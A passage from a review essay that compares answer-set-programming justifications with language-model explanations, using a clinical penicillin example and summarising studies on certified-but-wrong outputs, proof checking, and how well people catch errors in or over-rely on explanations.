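| Task | Model alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
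| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Working out family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace has its largest lead over Chain-of-Verification on the robot task, where a program can track the position and the obstacles. In the competition, it leads by one problem. On family relationships, where there is little to calculate, it has no lead. For Ana's dose, VeryTrace would catch a wrong multiplication, but it would still rely on a language model to judge whether her infection is severe, which is the more important question.

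### Certified and wrong

A certificate is useful only if it covers the answer. In *ProofSketch*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2025) tested a system on 300 ProofWriter questions, each with the answer true, false or unknown. A program reads the facts and rules in each problem and derives everything that follows. If this settles the question, the system returns the result. Otherwise, a language model writes up to four short sketches, each with an answer and a few supporting claims. The system certifies a sketch if the program derived all its claims.

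With the small model Mistral-7B, the system certified 84% of the responses, and 52% of its answers were correct. Both figures come from the same 300 questions, so they give a minimum for the overlap. The system certified 252 responses and got 144 answers wrong. Only 48 responses had no certificate, so even if all 48 were wrong, at least 96 wrong answers had one:

84% + 48% − 100% = 32%

At least 32% of all responses were therefore both certified and wrong, which is at least 38% of the certified responses. Sheshanarayana and Magar describe certified responses as having received "complete mathematical verification". The other two models were more accurate and each had a certification rate of 42%, so their figures do not imply that any certified responses were wrong.

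Such cases can occur because the algorithm checks the claims but not whether the answer follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Ana is infected and that infected people are contagious, and the question is whether Ana is allergic. The correct answer is "unknown", but a model could answer "true" and support this with the claims that Ana is infected and contagious. Both claims can be derived from the facts, so the response would get a certificate.

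The certificate could easily have covered the answer too. If the program has read the facts and rules correctly and derived everything that follows from them, the answer to any question it cannot settle is "unknown", and no language model is needed. A reader who sees the word "certified" needs to know which sentence the checker confirmed.

### Models without a checker

If language models could reliably check formal arguments themselves, separate checkers would matter less. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* using ASPBench, which is unrelated to Szeider's ASP-Bench. They gave 14 models logic programs without a solver. The models had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, judge whether a proposed set was an answer set, or find one.

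The best models did very well on single statements, with o3-mini scoring 0.98 out of 1. The models were much worse at finding a complete answer set, succeeding on average in 23.2% of cases for generated programs and 8.6% for classic programs such as Sudoku and job scheduling. DeepSeek-R1 found a correct answer set for 81.7% of the generated programs when they were written as code, but only 29.7% when they were described in English.

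The models also made many mistakes when they only had to check a proposed answer set. On average, they misjudged 41% of the correct sets and 39% of the sets from which Ren and colleagues had deleted one statement. A short checking program makes neither kind of mistake for logic programs without "or" in their conclusions.

The names in a program also affected the models' scores, though they would not change a solver's answers. On the task with single statements, the models averaged 0.70 when the names were random words and 0.67 when they were labels such as P1.

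These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones reason far better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) evaluated 24 models released between late 2024 and spring 2026. In its benchmark, ProofGrid, models write proofs in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program then checks the proofs, allowing small notation mistakes and reporting the first real error.

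Leading models did well on the basic tasks. On one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs for 94% of the problems, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1. On a harder task, o3 scored 22%, and no model solved the hardest tasks. Models often planned a proof well but made mistakes carrying it out.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often rejected steps from their own proofs when shown those steps alone. In a long proof, for instance, a model might infer that Ben is allergic because allergic patients never get penicillin and Ben didn't get any. The same model might correctly call that inference invalid when asked about it alone. This gives some support to VeryTrace's practice of giving the auditing model one step at a time. It also means that a model's confidence in its own proof is poor evidence that the proof is valid.

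The failures in both studies matter less when a model can run a checker and try again. Szeider's agent, which could run clingo, solved all the problems it was given, although some took many attempts.

### Turning a proof back into prose

Few nurses can read Lean or a justification tree, so a clinic might use a language model to turn the tree into a short letter. That letter would be unchecked, even though the checker has confirmed the tree.

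Suppose the tree for Ana contains the line "there is no evidence that the patient ana is allergic to penicillin". In rewording this to sound more natural, a language model could overstate it and write that Ana is not allergic. It could also add that she has taken penicillin before, which appears nowhere in the tree. A programmer can introduce the first error through a sentence pattern in s(CASP), but that error is in the file and affects every letter. A language model may make the error in some letters and not in others. If the letter mentions that a solver produced the recommendation, readers may trust its wording more than they should.

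Ren and colleagues gave a model less freedom when they prepared the English versions of their programs. Fixed templates produced the sentences, GPT-4o-mini corrected the grammar and punctuation, and people then checked the results. The templates use "explicitly false" for one kind of negation and "there is no evidence that" for the other, so a correction that replaced the second phrase with "false" would change the problem.

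AI-written mathematics has the same gap between the proof and the prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. A similar question arose when OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, without any mechanical check. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced.

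Aaronson has little patience with people who call a result wrong because of small differences between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper. He has a point, because a correct Lean proof establishes its theorem even if the paper gives a different argument. But when the two differ, a mathematician who reads only the paper is reading an argument that Lean never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, even if it is given solutions to the halting problem, the standard example of a task no computer can do. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but a clinic needs only a few kinds of sentence. The clinic could have the model put the number of a tree node after each sentence of the letter. A program could then reject any letter that skips a node or has an unnumbered sentence. The nurse would still have to compare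 the wording, but the numbers would show which node to compare with each sentence.

Prose can also be accurate and still hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that extends his 2016 theorem. He presumes the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it, and he finds OpenAI's reasoning document interesting but opaque. The AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

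## Do people check symbolic explanations better?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could show two groups of nurses the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and give one group s(CASP)'s justifications and the other a language model's explanations. They could then count how many wrong recommendations each group caught.

Existing studies cover parts of the question. Some test whether an explanation helps people predict what a system will do in the next case, which matters to an auditor. Others test whether people notice a mistake in the explanation itself, which matters to a nurse. Many only ask people how well they think they understood, which is a poor guide to either ability.

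### Leaving out what makes no difference

The study closest to ASP simplified its explanations to see whether people would learn more from them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, started from the output of xclingo and changed it in two ways. Removal drops a detail that holds in every case under consideration. Grouping, which they call clustering, merges details that have the same effect. They illustrate both with a program about flowers:

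```
needs_water :- habitat_water.
needs_water :- habitat_mud.
scent :- spiky, needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf.
```

Suppose there are three flowers, all with spiky leaves. The first grows in water and has a large head, the second grows in mud and has a small head, and the third grows in sand and has a large head. Only the first has a scent. Dropping `spiky` doesn't change that, because all three flowers are spiky. Water and mud both lead to `needs_water`, so one condition can stand for both:

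```
needs_water :- habitat_water_or_mud.
scent :- needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf.
```

To make this exact, let P be the program, F the facts about one case, AS the answer sets, and m the mapping that removes and groups details. The simplification is acceptable if this holds for every F in a chosen set of cases:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

In words, solving the original program and then simplifying its answer sets must give the same result as simplifying first and then solving.

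The guarantee covers only the chosen cases. If a smooth-leaved flower grows in water and has a large head, the short program classifies it as scented and the original doesn't. The clinic's stricter rule, which requires a negative allergy test before penicillin, could have the same problem. If every patient in the chosen set has a negative test, the definition allows the programmer to remove that requirement. The explanations then mention only the infection, and a nurse who learns the rule from them won't know that the next patient needs a test.

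In the experiment, people learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples that belonged to a category, such as flowers with a scent, along with explanations. They then classified six new examples without explanations and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person saw one of four versions of the explanations: full, grouped, with details removed, or both grouped and with details removed. These are the results, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the versions made no difference:

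| Measure | All four versions | Pairs that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 | Grouped above full (T = 2.75, p = 0.009); both changes above full (T = 2.52, p = 0.016) |
| Answer time | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 | Both changes faster than full (T = −3.23, p = 0.018) and faster than grouping alone (T = 3.25, p = 0.017) |
| Confidence | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 | None |

The result for accuracy is fragile. The overall p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-values for the pairs seem uncorrected for the number of comparisons. Four versions make six pairs, so the simplest correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and neither pair would meet it.

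The groups were also uneven in size. 19 people saw the full version, 19 the grouped one, 15 the one with details removed, and 44 the one with both changes. These add up to 97, but the paper reports a final sample of 99, and subtracting the five exclusions from the 103 people who finished leaves 98. One or two people could matter when a result is this close to the limit.

The result for time is stronger. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the time saved to removal, and people were faster when removal was added to grouping. But the paper reports no significant time saving from removal alone. With only 15 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

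Two features of the design favoured the simplified versions. The researchers used all the examples, including the ones they used for testing, to work out which details were irrelevant, so nobody met a case in which the short explanation would have misled them. Grouped explanations also contain extra information. Somebody who reads only that a flower grows in "water" has to guess whether mud counts, which "water or mud" makes clear. This extra information, rather than the shorter text, may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

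All the explanations were correct, so the experiment measured how well people learn a rule, not whether they would find an error in an explanation. xclingo doesn't explain default negation, so the programs used ASP's stricter negation. As a result, participants never had to interpret "there is no evidence that", the line that matters most in Ana's case.

An earlier pilot, *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and colleagues, 2025), tested 71 students of psychology or computer science with the same kinds of plants and mushrooms. Neither accuracy (F = 0.74, p = 0.53) nor confidence (F = 0.19, p = 0.91) differed significantly between versions. The researchers suspected that asking whether each specimen was "dangerous" had led some people to answer yes out of caution. The full explanations may also have been easy enough already.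 The later study used neutral categories, but one null result and one borderline result don't settle whether simpler ASP explanations make people more accurate.

### Who should write the words?

Researchers can also study explanations by having a program learn logical rules from examples, then explaining the same rules in different words. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* with a strategy for finding the faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the suspect gates as evenly as possible. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven yields 0.54 bits.

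A learning program expressed this strategy as logic programs. One group of people then read language models' explanations of these programs, another read an expert's short explanations, and a third practised with feedback but no explanations. The final sample was 144 people. The groups didn't differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), or on two related tasks, finding a clog in water pipes (p = 0.85) and finding a number in an ordered list (p = 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done better on their first trial, those who read the expert's explanations did best on circuits. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs testing in another experiment.

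Language models had rated the machine-written explanations above handwritten templates from earlier studies. Some of the highly rated ones were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. A developer who uses a language model to choose between explanations could therefore pick a well-written one that teaches people nothing or something false.

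The templates had worked before, in the 2021 study *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, where Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used handwritten explanations of learned rules to teach people a winning strategy for a game. Ai and colleagues conclude from that study that an explanation does harm when it is harder to understand than the problem is to solve unaided. By this reasoning, nobody needs help with the clinic's two-line program, and a hundred-step argument from Cyc may be worse than no explanation. Justifications should be most useful somewhere between these extremes, but the studies don't show where.

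People may still prefer a language model's prose. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) compared a language model's explanations of an agent's decisions with those from a template that turned the same decision path into text, much as s(CASP)'s templates do with a tree. People preferred the language model's explanations, and liked them about as much when they contained invented details. If a clinic let its nurses choose between s(CASP)'s clumsy sentences and a language model's letter, they would probably choose the letter, and might do so even if it contained an invented remark about Ana's previous treatment.

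*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), an older system, gives some evidence that a formal proof can help people predict what a system will do. It trained a neural network to check claims against evidence by writing a small proof. Each step replaces a phrase in the claim with a phrase from the evidence and labels the relation between them. For instance, when the network replaces "short story" with "novel", it labels the two as mutually exclusive. A simple automaton then determines from these labels alone whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The proof is therefore faithful to that last step, but it doesn't show why the network assigned those labels.

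People who knew nothing about this kind of logic predicted the system's decisions correctly 81.67% of the time when they saw the proofs, compared with 69.44% when they saw only the evidence. That is useful to an auditor, but the second group saw no explanation at all, so a language model's explanation might have helped just as much. The test also didn't measure whether people could tell if a decision was right, since correctly predicting a wrong decision counted as a success.

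### Finding a planted mistake

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to the nurse's. They planted errors in step-by-step solutions to school word problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 5 feet times 10 feet, or 50 square feet, and a faulty solution might convert the inches incorrectly.

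Each participant saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The plain format was ordinary text. The other three let people step through the solution, and presented it as highlighted text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph whose arrows run from the given numbers to the answer. People had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, point to the faulty step. After the exclusion of four people who had been too fast or too slow, 125 undergraduates remained:

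| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a person who called them all incorrect would have got 90% of the verdicts right and beaten the average in every group. The middle column is better evidence, because a reader who assumes a solution is wrong still has to find the faulty step. In that column, the graph scored 19 points higher than plain text, and all three interactive formats beat plain text significantly. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely to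 be correct for all three.

The presentation must have been what helped people, because a language model produced the content of all four formats from the same solutions. No solver had checked the steps in the graph, and most of the graphs contained a mistake, so the result doesn't support justification trees, even though a graph of reasoning steps looks a lot like one. The graph format itself may not have helped, because the three interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another in verdicts. They also shared features that plain text lacked, such as a summary of the problem beside the solution and a fixed colour for each quantity. A developer could add these to a language model's explanations or to s(CASP)'s trees, but a tree printed as a long block of indented text would lack them.

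Graphs have shown less benefit in studies of real formal proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four experiments with about 400 people in all. The proofs used description logics, which people use to define the concepts of a field such as medicine and the relations between them. When participants compared formats directly, most preferred short proofs in the form of trees. But their preferences made no difference to how well they understood the proofs, and the researchers found no sign that the best format depended on a person's ability in logic.

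Reasoning ability mattered more. In one of the experiments, scores on a 16-question test of general reasoning accounted for 30% of the variation in how well 101 people solved logic tasks. Even experts disagree about which proofs are easier to read. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics. When they compared a detailed proof with a shorter one, six found the shorter one easier, one preferred the detailed one, and three saw no difference.

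The first experiment by Alrabbaa and colleagues used medical examples, including a proof that amputating a finger amounts to amputating the hand. Some participants spotted the odd premise at once, without looking at the proof. This spoiled the measurement, so the later experiments used letters or nonsense words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." But the accidental finding is good news for anyone who wants to know whether a clinic can trust its program, because people who know the subject can find a false premise without following the logic, as long as the explanation states the premise.

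### What readers overlook

A premise that is missing is much harder to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one explanation each. The explanation argued that the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They had left some explanations intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways:

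| What the researchers did | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Left out an important premise or step | 39.4% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |

Six in ten people missed the omissions, even though they had just read in the question what to look for. Park and colleagues also examined explanations that six models had written without interference, and omissions were the most common fault in them.

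This is a problem for advocates of ASP because a solver already keeps contradictions out of a justification, and those were the errors that people in this experiment found most easily. The faults that remain in the program include omissions, such as the missing exception for methotrexate and the allergy that nobody entered. s(CASP) handles the missing allergy better than most systems because its justification includes a line about the lack of evidence for an allergy. None of these studies tested whether a busy nurse would act on that line, though it would be easy to test.

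Tone also mattered. When Park and colleagues added words such as "definitely" and "obvious", people reported fewer errors, but they did not agree more with the verdict or say they trusted the system more. s(CASP)'s templates use the same flat wording for every answer, which may be a small advantage, though a language model that polishes the wording could easily remove it.

People who agreed with a verdict also tended to trust the system (r = 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error. A nurse who already thinks Ana should have penicillin will probably not read the justification very critically, whichever system produced it.

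### Convincing and wrong

An explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation. This is called over-reliance, and Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured it with GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Eighty people judged whether claims were true, with different kinds of help. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. These are the shares of claims that people judged correctly:

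| What people saw | GPT-3.5's explanation was right | GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People read the explanation in about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was worse than chance. Adding the passages didn't reliably help, although people spent time reading them. Those who recognized a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected a claim about where a judge had died and been buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so readers have fewer such clues when an answer is wrong.

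Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, repeated the idea with problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school and could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems. Half of the answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1, were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

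| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for chains of thought, which didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. One-sided arguments raised that rate by about four judgements in a hundred, but the figures come without significance tests. A fairer reading is that most explanations helped people recognise correct answers and did little to help them reject wrong ones.

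Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. A different model had written the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 answered, so they could not be a record of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones. Readers evidently can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so they would have to learn from somebody else that s(CASP)'s explanations are.

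Self-reports have the same weakness in other studies. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text from a language model to charts that explain the decisions of other AI systems. With the added text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. Such ratings can also rise when the text is wrong.

Showing sources and hiding the answer both look promising as remedies. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike, but that showing sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. ASP programmers can attach a source to every rule for readers to look up. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), people judged how far members of an online community trusted one another, and the researchers showed them language models' reasoning without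 the final answer to encourage careful reading. A clinic could similarly ask the nurse for a decision before revealing the program's recommendation.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted errors least often when they saw arguments for and against an answer. Showing both sides also raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it when that explanation was right. One reason is that a language model can argue for any claim. When asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins, GPT-3.5 stated that he did, although he ranked fifth.

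s(CASP) can't do that. It justifies the opposite answer only if the program supports it, as with the donkey that could have been a musician, and otherwise the query fails. A reader who sees that the opposing case failed has learned something real about the program. But if nobody has entered Ana's allergy, the case against giving her penicillin fails too, and a nurse could take that as one more reason to go ahead.
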